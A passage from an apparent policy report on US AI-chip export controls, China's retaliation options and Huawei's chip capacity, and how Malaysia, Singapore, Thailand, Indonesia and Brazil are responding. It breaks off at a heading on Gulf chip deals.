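Promoters expect a country that runs on American technology to listen to Washington. American leverage comes from resupply, because a host has to replace its chips every few years and models need frequent updates from their developers. If world compute keeps growing at its present rate, a host that received no new chips for two years would see its share fall to less than a tenth of its previous level. BIS can impose such a cut-off by refusing licences. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS has required licences for the main Southeast Asian hosts as well as the UAE since November 2026, with exceptions for some American-linked or preapproved buyers.

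This leverage works slowly, because the chips already installed keep running. When Washington uses it, American firms lose sales and other customers begin to wonder about their own supply. Egan reports that even close allies were calling for computing that did not depend on the United States.

A host country could shut down a data centre in a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to the influence of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and think that a credible threat to take even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute offline would do real damage. If the Gulf received 5 to 10 per cent of new processors, Soliman's figure, its share of the world's compute would eventually reach that range. A host can also raise taxes or demand local partners after a foreign company has spent billions on a data centre.

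A host's threat to cut off computing is weaker than a threat to cut off oil, because oil left in the ground can be sold later while idle chips lose value every month. A new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would lose roughly $2 billion for each month it stood idle. Most of that loss falls on whoever owns the chips. A Gulf state that shut down its own company's data centre would bear it, but if Microsoft or Amazon owned the chips, the host would lose mainly taxes, electricity sales and its reputation. American ownership makes it easier for Washington to supervise a site, but it also lets the host threaten an American company's assets.

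A shutdown does the most harm when customers have no alternative. This is a problem for those who favor building in the Gulf because America is short of power. The more American companies rely on the Gulf to relieve that shortage, the less spare capacity they will have at home if a Gulf government turns against them.

The record so far suggests that the United States can gain some cooperation by offering chips. G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, gave up its stakes in Chinese technology firms while it was seeking American chips. The stakes reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by the same senior official who chairs G42, so the change was smaller than it looked.

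Washington has the most leverage over a host country before the chips arrive, when it can still refuse to send them and the host has no American systems it could switch off. It now has that leverage over Qatar, which agreed in November 2026 to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

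## China's position and what it can offer host countries

Chinese officials object to the American controls and to Washington's enforcement of them in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both raised these objections on 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips and on shipments to Malaysia and four other countries.

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. He also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's usual term for a country applying its own law to people abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if the United States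 persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The complaint about jurisdiction is accurate. A Malaysian company that buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer may now need American permission, although neither company is American or Chinese. Washington replies that the chips depend on American technology and that Chinese firms use overseas data centres to get access to chips they cannot buy at home. The Chinese government has claimed similar power. The rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 would have required licences for some goods made abroad with Chinese materials.

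It is harder to judge whether Washington broke an agreement. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing to the United States. American officials had already complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and because the understanding was tacit, each side can accuse the other of breaking it first.

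Chinese commentators also made an argument that may appeal to host countries. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that the rule must be partly intended to give American companies a commercial advantage, because it exempts eligible ones while imposing stricter terms on others. A host government that wants a locally owned data centre has reason to resent these unequal terms, since Microsoft or Amazon might get chips more easily for a site in the same town.

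### Rare earths as retaliation

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals that American factories need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip restrictions. These materials are used in products ranging from semiconductors to military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

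On 4 April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require licences for exports of seven of the seventeen rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Combs (2025) explained to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys. Mineral controls offset this disadvantage because they could do a lot of damage to American manufacturers.

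American factories began to shut down for lack of rare earths, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The United States and China agreed a 90-day tariff truce in May, but China was slow to issue export licences and Trump accused it of going back on the deal. After further talks in June, the United States eased restrictions on chips and software. China's magnet exports in June were more than seven times those in May (Caixin Global, 2025).

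China widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, and Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China agreed to suspend the additional controls and end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House account reported in Lowenkron (2025). In return, BIS suspended its new Affiliates Rule for a year. The rule had extended the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations, to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China had therefore used minerals to win a pause in an American export control as well as in tariffs.

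### Why China held back in November 2026

By 2 December, China had not taken the countermeasures it had threatened against the November 2026 rule. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued the rule, and agreed to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese account called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The rule stayed in force, and chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted.

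Five days later the Commerce Ministry extended its expiring suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing and the ban on exports to American military users remain in place. China can therefore restore the wider ban soon if the talks go badly.

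On 30 November the ministry announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots that July. The next day the ministry attacked the chip rule again but announced no measure against it.

It had reacted in the same way on 4 June. Shortly after BIS confirmed that Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed licences, a spokesperson condemned the American effort to close chip "loopholes" (Beijing Review, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). But when Washington added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", the Chinese Commerce Ministry restricted exports to ten American organisations and took measures against 46 companies in government procurement (MOFCOM, 2026).

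Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered a reason for China's restraint in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thought that divided officials in Washington were driving the new controls, that Trump was China's best hope of stopping them, and that cutting off rare earths would destroy the truce that gave Xi access to him. This is plausible, though the Chinese government may be saving its retaliation for the January deadlines. In either case, it has been bargaining over its own access to chips, and Malaysia and the other four countries that now need licences have so far gained nothing from that bargaining.

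### Cloud services, loans and open models

Chinese companies have more to offer host countries in ordinary digital services than in the most advanced chips. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Dubai, among other places. Huawei runs cloud services from several of the same countries and from Saudi Arabia. A local company can rent storage, software and AI tools from either provider much as it would from Amazon.

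Lee (2026) argues in a Hudson Institute memo, *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, that China can win customers in the region with weaker technology. In Lee's account, American companies sell the best product, but it is expensive and customers may have to wait for it. Chinese companies sell a cheaper product that is good enough and available now, and they accept lower profits to gain a presence. Google sponsored the research and competes with Chinese cloud companies in the region, so it would benefit if Washington took the warning seriously.

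Lee's best example is Indonet, an Indonesian technology company that distributes Alibaba Cloud's services and builds them into its own products. This gives Alibaba a local sales force and ties Indonet's growth to Alibaba. Huawei offers AI courses with the Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia, and Chinese firms have agreements to supply AI surveillance systems to governments or firms in six Southeast Asian countries.

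The Chinese state helps with finance. According to figures Lee reproduces, nine countries received about $13 billion in loans and investment from 2017 to 2022 under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's overseas infrastructure programme. Indonesia received $7.2 billion, Thailand $1.9 billion, the Philippines $1.3 billion and Malaysia $1.1 billion. The agreements Lee lists mostly concern broadband, mobile networks and online commerce.

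American companies have since announced larger sums for data centres. Domino Theory, a publication on Asian politics, lists plans in Malaysia alone of $6.5 billion from Oracle, $6.2 billion from Amazon and about $2 billion each from Google and Microsoft. The comparison is rough because these are company plans, while the Chinese figures cover loans and investments over an earlier period. It suggests that Chinese finance matters most in countries where American companies do not want to build. Lee similarly says that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar attract few firms from advanced economies and tend to adopt Chinese systems.

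Chinese developers also publish many of the open-weight models that Barath Harithas expected capped countries to build on. A Thai hospital could run one on its own servers without sending data abroad or paying for each question. Lee thinks these models will make businesses dependent on a Chinese system. This argument is more convincing for cloud contracts than for downloaded models, because a user can keep running a downloaded model even if relations with the developer break down. The user would still depend on Chinese developers for better versions.

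Chinese open-weight models do not need Chinese chips. Most Chinese developers have trained theirs on Nvidia hardware, and users can run them on it too. This is awkward for promoters of American AI exports, who expect chips, software and models to spread together. American chips sold to Malaysia might be used to run a Chinese model there, and refusing to sell them would not keep the model out.

### Malaysia's Huawei chips

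In May 2025 Malaysia came close to adopting Chinese chips and models together. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched a project by the company Skyvast, with Huawei and another firm, Leadyo. The project would install about 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips and run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Teo described it as the first such system at national scale outside China and as the foundation of Malaysia's "sovereign" AI infrastructure.

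Teo argued that Malaysia had depended too much on foreign cloud services and risked becoming one of the "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others". This complaint resembles Chinese criticism of American controls, but a Huawei system would also have been foreign. Nvidia was already working with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL on a $4.3 billion plan for locally owned computing. Domino Theory saw no reason why the Huawei project would give Malaysia more independence than the YTL plan.

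David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, quickly wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just in time. The day after the launch, Malaysia's trade ministry said the project was a private initiative without official endorsement. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim insisted that the country was "fiercely independent".

The Malaysian government had strong reasons to retreat. On 6 May it had begun talks with Washington on tariffs and chip controls, and a delegation was about to go there. BIS had also just warned against using Ascend chips. According to Domino Theory, some analysts thought the White House's attention led to the withdrawal. It is unclear whether the companies later installed the chips without official support.

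Sacks treated the episode as proof that China would fill any gap, but the project was small. Even if all 3,000 chips were Huawei's 910C, the better of its two main models at the time, their peak computing power would have equalled about 2,300 Nvidia H100s. The 36,000 Nvidia B200s reportedly planned for ByteDance in Malaysia equal about 82,000 H100s. Malaysia's retreat shows that Washington could discourage a small purchase, but not whether Huawei could have supplied a large one, which depends on how many chips the company can make.

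### Could Huawei supply a large data centre?

In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a study for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The H100e column gives each chip's peak rate of 16-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's.

| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
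|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 2022 | 376 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Huawei 910C | 2024 | 752 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. The table gives maximum speeds, but in DeepSeek's tests the 910C reached only about 60 per cent of the H100's performance. The 910C also does less than half as much arithmetic per watt as the B200, so a host with a fixed power connection would get less than half as much computing from it as it would with B200s.

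Huawei's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's mainly because they are less powerful. Huawei's 910B sold for about $16,000 in China and Nvidia's H100 for $44,000 at release, so the price per unit of arithmetic was about the same. Buyers also need Huawei's software, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their programs from Nvidia's software. It would have to do the same for foreign buyers, who often have fewer skilled programmers than Tencent.

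The number of chips China can make is a bigger problem. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei's target for 2025 was 400,000 of the 910B and 910C combined. Using Blablová and Rahman's figures, the Institute for Progress estimate for 2026 that Feith cited comes to roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

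The AI data centres that Malaysia alone planned for 2027 would hold at least 2 million H100e if they were filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output could supply at most a fifth of that, leaving nothing for China, where companies already used about 2.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's estimate. The promoters' warning that China would fill any gap is therefore wrong for large data centres at present.

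Buying from Huawei is more reasonable for small orders than for large ones. An order of 3,000 chips would take less than 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output if the higher estimate of that output is right. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have planned to train models on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference. A ministry that wants to run an open-weight model for its staff needs only inference, so a modest Huawei system might be enough.

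### Why Huawei makes so few chips

Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. Fewer than half of the advanced chips SMIC makes reportedly work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC. In the past, TSMC made an estimated two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for companies secretly buying for Huawei. It stopped supplying one of them, Sophgo, after the chips turned up in Huawei's products, and Huawei can no longer count on TSMC for part of its supply.

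An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data moves quickly between the two. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have not been able to make enough to meet Huawei's needs.

If memory is the scarce part, Huawei cannot ship more AI chips just by making more processors. Each 910C uses 128 gigabytes of this memory and performs about 6 trillion operations a second per gigabyte, compared with nearly 12 trillion for Nvidia's B200. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much memory as Nvidia to supply the same peak computing power. It could design chips with less memory relative to their computing power, but their processors would then spend more time waiting for data, especially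 during inference.

### What would change the answer

Huawei's Ascend 960 series is due in 2027. If memory is still scarce, the series will increase China's total computing power only to the extent that it does more arithmetic with each gigabyte of memory. The number of chips Huawei ships will therefore be a better guide to the increase than their peak speed.

Chinese memory production could matter more. Blablová and Rahman found that memory bandwidth had grown by about 24 per cent a year on Chinese chips and 13 per cent on others. They thought Chinese chips might catch up as soon as the next generation if these trends continued. That looks optimistic, because the B200's bandwidth was two and a half times the 910C's, and closing that gap at those average rates would take about ten years. To catch up sooner, China would need a sudden improvement, and its factories would have to produce the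 better memory in large volumes.

Huawei's exports also depend on demand at home. If Chinese companies can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad, they will want more of Huawei's. Investors seem to expect this, since SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the November rule. Large American chip sales to China would instead free Huawei chips for export, as Anthropic and Feith have warned.

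A large delivery of chips abroad would be the clearest sign that China could compete for large data centres, since announcements like Teo's are easy to make. To match ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, Huawei would have to ship about 108,000 of its 910C chips, more than a quarter of its production target for 2025. If Huawei exported that many while Chinese developers were still short of chips, the Chinese government would be putting influence abroad ahead of its own companies' needs.

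## What the host countries want and the rules they have made

Huawei cannot yet supply enough chips to fill a large data centre, so a country that wants one has to buy American chips. In much of Southeast Asia the owners of these data centres also depend on Chinese customers, and host governments would like to keep both the chips and the customers. They hope for investment, skilled jobs and some control over the AI that their ministries and companies use, and they resent depending on others for it. In July 2026 an Indonesian deputy minister complained that the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain while other governments used their control of key technologies as a weapon (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026).

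### State buyers in the Gulf, private landlords in Southeast Asia

Companies that Gulf governments own or influence, such as Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi, buy the chips, while the governments' sovereign funds buy shares in American AI firms. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and Qatar's fund owns shares in Anthropic. These stakes earn money for a Gulf state if American AI companies prosper, even if its own chips arrive late. They probably also give those companies a reason to speak up for that state in Washington.

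Private companies run most of the data centre business in Southeast Asia. Many are more like landlords than AI firms, providing a building, electricity and cooling while their tenants bring the servers, an arrangement called colocation. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that only 16 per cent of the region's data centres belong to the companies that use them, compared with 48 per cent of capacity in the United States. American private equity funds, regional conglomerates and operators with links to China own the rest and borrow mostly from banks.

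Ownership affects how well a government can bargain with Washington. A Gulf ruler can promise that G42 will drop a Chinese supplier and make sure it does, while a Malaysian minister deals with 117 approved projects under many owners and has little idea who their tenants are. Holland & Knight describe an exception to the new American licence requirements for UAE transactions that involve only preapproved entities. In Malaysia, a company must have an American parent to qualify for the exception, so a locally owned company must apply for a licence however careful it is about its customers.

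### Johor and its Chinese customers

Approved investment in Malaysian data centres rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (more than $20 billion) in the first half of 2026, when it made up 43.9 per cent of all approved investment in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Roughly 60 per cent of the country's data centres are in Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. Singapore is short of land and power and rations new sites. In August 2026 it provisionally gave four operators just 50 megawatts each.

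The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that data centres and cloud services made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment over the first nine months of 2026. Together the two percentages imply a share of only about a fifth in the third quarter. Approvals may therefore have begun to slow before the American rule of November, although one very large project can distort a quarter's figure.

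Malaysian law does not require operators to name their customers, so estimates of the Chinese share are rough. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts served the Chinese market. Analysts cited in The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* put the share at 30 to 45 per cent. Garcia Herrero puts it at more than 45 per cent in both Malaysia and Thailand. For those two countries plus Singapore and Indonesia, she estimates 32 per cent if only the owners and tenants that Natixis could identify are counted, and 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

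Several industry and government sources also told The Straits Times that ByteDance alone leases about 90 per cent of Johor's computing capacity. If Johor's share of capacity matches its share of data centres, ByteDance would lease 54 per cent of the national total, more than most estimates for all Chinese companies combined. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, unless it covers only AI chips.

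A large Chinese tenant may also use few AI chips. A source familiar with DayOne, one of the region's biggest operators, said TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and ran ordinary processors there. American officials have exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, from the new limits on remote access. Part of the Chinese business in Johor can therefore continue.

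Until November 2026, Nvidia set the strictest limit on Chinese customers in Malaysia. It reportedly required its cloud partners to share some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. The cap did not apply to landlords that were not Nvidia partners.

### What Malaysia controls

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. It does not require a licence to import AI chips. The trade ministry promised "strict legal action" against anyone who broke the rules. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* says the permit in effect makes Malaysia an extension of the American controls.

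The permit applies only when a chip crosses the border, so it does not affect a Chinese company that rents the chip in Johor. It is also hard to enforce, because officials who lack import records cannot easily tell when a chip has left. A rack of restricted Nvidia chips that reached a Malaysian buyer in late 2025, after the permit had come into force, was later found in Shanghai. The Rakyat Post wrote that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop such re-exports. That seems inconsistent with the permit, and weak enforcement seems the more likely problem.

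Pressure on the Malaysian government rose in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, because it had no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally asked it to. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. On 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia moved to warn every data centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

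Johari has also promised a law that will make operators report how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry will ask only about chips subject to US export controls. American officials will in effect decide which chips a Malaysian company must declare to its own government, and a company that imported Huawei chips would not have to declare them.

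The Digital Ministry expects to present its data centre bill in 2027. Operators with large Chinese customers have until about mid-February to obtain an American licence, so most will have to settle who their tenants are before the bill passes. Johari admitted that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. On 30 November he urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records. He had earlier told operators that if they were not prepared to comply with American rules, they "should not operate in Malaysia".

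### Too few inspectors, or too little reason to look

*The US-China AI Chip War*, an analysis on Fulcrum, the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, argues that many governments in the region are held back from policing chips more by a lack of capacity than by a lack of will. The American rules depend on a buyer's ultimate parent company, but Chinese technology firms often own foreign subsidiaries through layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, and they change these structures when they merge or reorganise. A Malaysian regulator would have to trace the ownership to the ultimate parent and check it again later.

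MSFusion, one of the blacklisted companies in Malaysia, shows how quickly an ownership chain can change. Megaspeed listed it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. By 2026 its only shareholder on the Malaysian register was a Cayman Islands company, so an official checking the register would not have found Megaspeed named as the owner.

Capacity is probably only part of the explanation. When Malaysia introduced its exit permit with immediate effect in 2025, it could also have required operators to name their customers. That would have risked driving away a large part of the demand behind its biggest source of new investment. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, also pointed out that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that a colocation landlord may not know who uses the servers in its building.

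US policy now makes it riskier for host countries to remain ignorant of export-control evasion. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a licence, it takes into account the destination country's own export controls and its cooperation with the United States. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export system.

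### How Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil answered

BIS named the five countries as places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Singapore's reputation is the most exposed, since it presents itself as a place where companies obey the law. Two ministries replied that Singapore did not "condone" companies that used their links with it to break other countries' laws, including export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, promised firm action against companies that break Singapore's own laws, a narrower commitment. The case against Megaspeed in Singapore concerns suspected false declarations about server sales.

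Singapore's enforcement is the strongest of the five, but it has had trouble getting help from the United States. Its investigators opened the Megaspeed case in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the investigators had received very little information from Supermicro, an American server maker involved in the sales, and had told American officials about this.

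Singapore is asking Washington for "trusted access" for its companies and is well placed to wait for it. Natixis links only about 15 per cent of Singapore's data-centre capacity to China, and operators there can choose their tenants because space is scarce. An executive at Digital Realty, which has one of the new 50-megawatt allocations, said it might favour customers that can import chips more easily under the new rule. Those customers will often be American. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* forecasts a two-tier market in which American cloud companies are exempt while local operators wait for licences.

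Thailand is more exposed. Chinese-linked capacity makes up about the same share there as in Malaysia, and in May 2026 American authorities linked a Bangkok firm with ties to the national AI programme to the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of servers. Shortly before the rule, the prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said American policy was unlikely to affect the country. Afterwards Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them. She also warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

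Thuntee Sukchotrat, who runs a Thai software company, doubted whether the existing regulators could supervise all this. As the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕*, he gave the example of a user who logs in through a properly authorised account but receives a service that needs an American licence. Thai officials would have to find out who owns the customer and who benefits from the computing, without exposing personal data or business secrets.

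Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, replied that the country used its chips in accordance with international law, was a friend of the United States and had always been nonaligned, as The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) reports. Washington's complaint was about American law and the risk of diversion, not international law. By 27 November the ministry had a fuller plan to agree a common position across government, strengthen enforcement and open talks with Washington, according to *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*.

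Hafid also asked operators to know their customers and what those customers use the computing for. Asking about use goes further than Malaysia's planned disclosures, but so far it is only a request. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher in Jakarta, told CNA in *US AI chip export curbs* that the government should consult businesses first and examine import data to learn how many AI chips have entered the country and which data centres are running them.

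Brazil is far from the suspected smuggling routes. American officials included it in the rule because its data centres were growing quickly and Huawei runs cloud services there, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), but they did not accuse it of deliberately diverting chips. The Brazilian government stressed that the rule was a licence requirement, not a ban, and set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effect. It also plans tax incentives for data centres, called Redata. A ByteDance-linked complex is under construction at Pecém in the north-east.

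Brazil's software association, ABES, objected mainly to unequal treatment. Amazon can receive chips in Brazil without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports, while a Brazilian rival must apply for a licence for each transaction. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the American security concern is serious but argues that Brazil will need a foreign government's continuing permission to build its own infrastructure. The licensing rules reduce Brazil's independence, though the government has not yet estimated how much investment is at risk. A planned federal supercomputer could also be affected.

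### What residents gain and what they pay

The investment figures overstate what a host country receives. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and Malaysia imports them, so much of the money goes abroad. The rest goes to local builders, landowners, the electricity company and conglomerates such as YTL that own data centres. A finished site has few permanent jobs, mainly for technicians, guards and managers. If each of Malaysia's 117 projects employed 200 people, a high estimate for the smaller ones, they would provide about 23,000 jobs in a labour force of some 17 million. Construction employs more people, but those jobs are temporary.

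Electricity demand is the largest local burden. Johari put the combined maximum demand of the 117 projects at about 23.5 gigawatts, more than the roughly 20 gigawatts that all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its 2024 peak. Developers will not build all of that capacity. By June 2026 they had signed supply agreements for 8.4 gigawatts, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. That is six times the 1.4 gigawatts that the industry estimate covers.

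The agreements can hurt residents even if nobody builds the data centres. An electricity company has to plan generation and grid lines for the demand it has promised to meet, and other customers may end up paying for any capacity that goes unused. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators had sometimes reserved far more power than they needed to lock in the price, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. In October Johari told Parliament that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity whether or not they used it. This rightly puts the risk on the developers, as long as they stay solvent.

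A data centre's water use depends on how it is cooled. Data centres that cool by evaporation use roughly 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common industry average. At that rate, 1.4 gigawatts running at full load would use about 60 million litres a day, as much as 300,000 people using 200 litres each at home. Closed liquid-cooling systems need far less water but usually more electricity, so a government in a hot climate that restricts the use of either water or electricity increases demand for the other.

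Residents also carry financial risk through their banks. Southeast Asian banks provided about $15 billion, or 31 per cent, of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that Garcia Herrero counts for the region's data centres since 2023. Malaysian bankers told The Straits Times that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects until Washington clarified its rules. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in the week when investors began to worry about its exposure to Megaspeed. YTL denies that its data centres helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

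### Can a host stay neutral?

*Courting the "compute neutrals"*, an article by Seer and Tseng, two analysts at a Taiwanese think tank, describes Malaysia as a "compute neutral", a country that works with both powers and is aligned with neither. Malaysia profited from its neutrality because American firms sold the chips and Chinese firms paid to use them. Washington has since restricted rentals as well as shipments of the chips, which limits the customers Malaysia can serve.

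Malaysian operators cannot easily absorb the loss of Chinese customers. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites a cost model in which a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. If an Nvidia partner had rented out its whole cluster, with Chinese customers at the permitted 49 per cent, and they all left, it would be renting out only 51 per cent and would lose money every month until it found enough new customers. Licences could prevent this for some operators, but nobody yet knows how readily BIS will grant them. Nvidia has paused server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it works out how to comply.

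American companies are the most likely to replace the Chinese customers. They are short of power at home and exempt from the licence requirement, and they already account for about 30 per cent of Malaysia's contracted power. If they moved into the empty halls, Malaysia would keep its data centres, but American firms would control far more of the computing inside them. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, would prefer the government to encourage more domestic use of AI. That would give Malaysia more control over its own systems, although local demand seems unlikely to replace several hundred megawatts of Chinese demand quickly.

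Malaysia will keep some neutrality. It can still host TikTok's ordinary processors, sell cloud services from Alibaba and Huawei, and welcome Chinese factories. In the first nine months of 2026, China and Singapore each supplied around RM38 billion of its approved foreign investment, and the United States supplied RM60 billion. However, Seer and Tseng note that Malaysia's trade agreement with Washington contains clauses meant to stop the country from jeopardising essential American interests. The government has already chosen the American side on advanced chips, since its officials are telling operators to follow American rules.

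The Chinese government could penalize that choice by discouraging investment, as Fulcrum warns. So far it has directed its complaints at Washington. It also has a reason not to penalize the host countries, because Chinese companies still want to use any computing there that BIS will license or exempt.

Ong and Fulcrum call for Southeast Asian governments to coordinate so that neither power can play them off against each other. A joint refusal to police Chinese customers would be hard to sustain, because the first country to satisfy BIS could attract projects from its neighbours. Singapore is already negotiating access for its own companies. A common system for checking who owns a customer would be easier to agree on, and regulators in each country would no longer have to trace the same Cayman Islands companies separately.

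## Chips for the Middle East: what was promised, on what conditions, and what has arrived

Malaysian data centres could buy American chips without a licence until November 2026, but buyers in the Gulf have needed licences since 2023, so each Gulf government has had to bargain with Washington for its chips. Accounts of these deals often fail to distinguish the chips officials have announced from those BIS has licensed and those that have arrived, even though the gaps are large. The first big deal, in May 2025, was supposed to bring the UAE up to half a million chips a year. Six months later its main AI company got a licence for 35,000, and the first batch arrived six months after that.

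### G42 moves towards the United States

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. American officials worried that China would benefit from any chips G42 bought, because the company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. G42 gave up both, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

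Microsoft's stake in G42 gave an American company with a lot to lose a close view of G42's business, but it did not settle how many chips G42 could have. The Biden administration licensed chip exports to the Gulf case by case, and its AI Diffusion Rule would have put the UAE in a middle tier of countries with capped chip imports.

### The May 2025 framework

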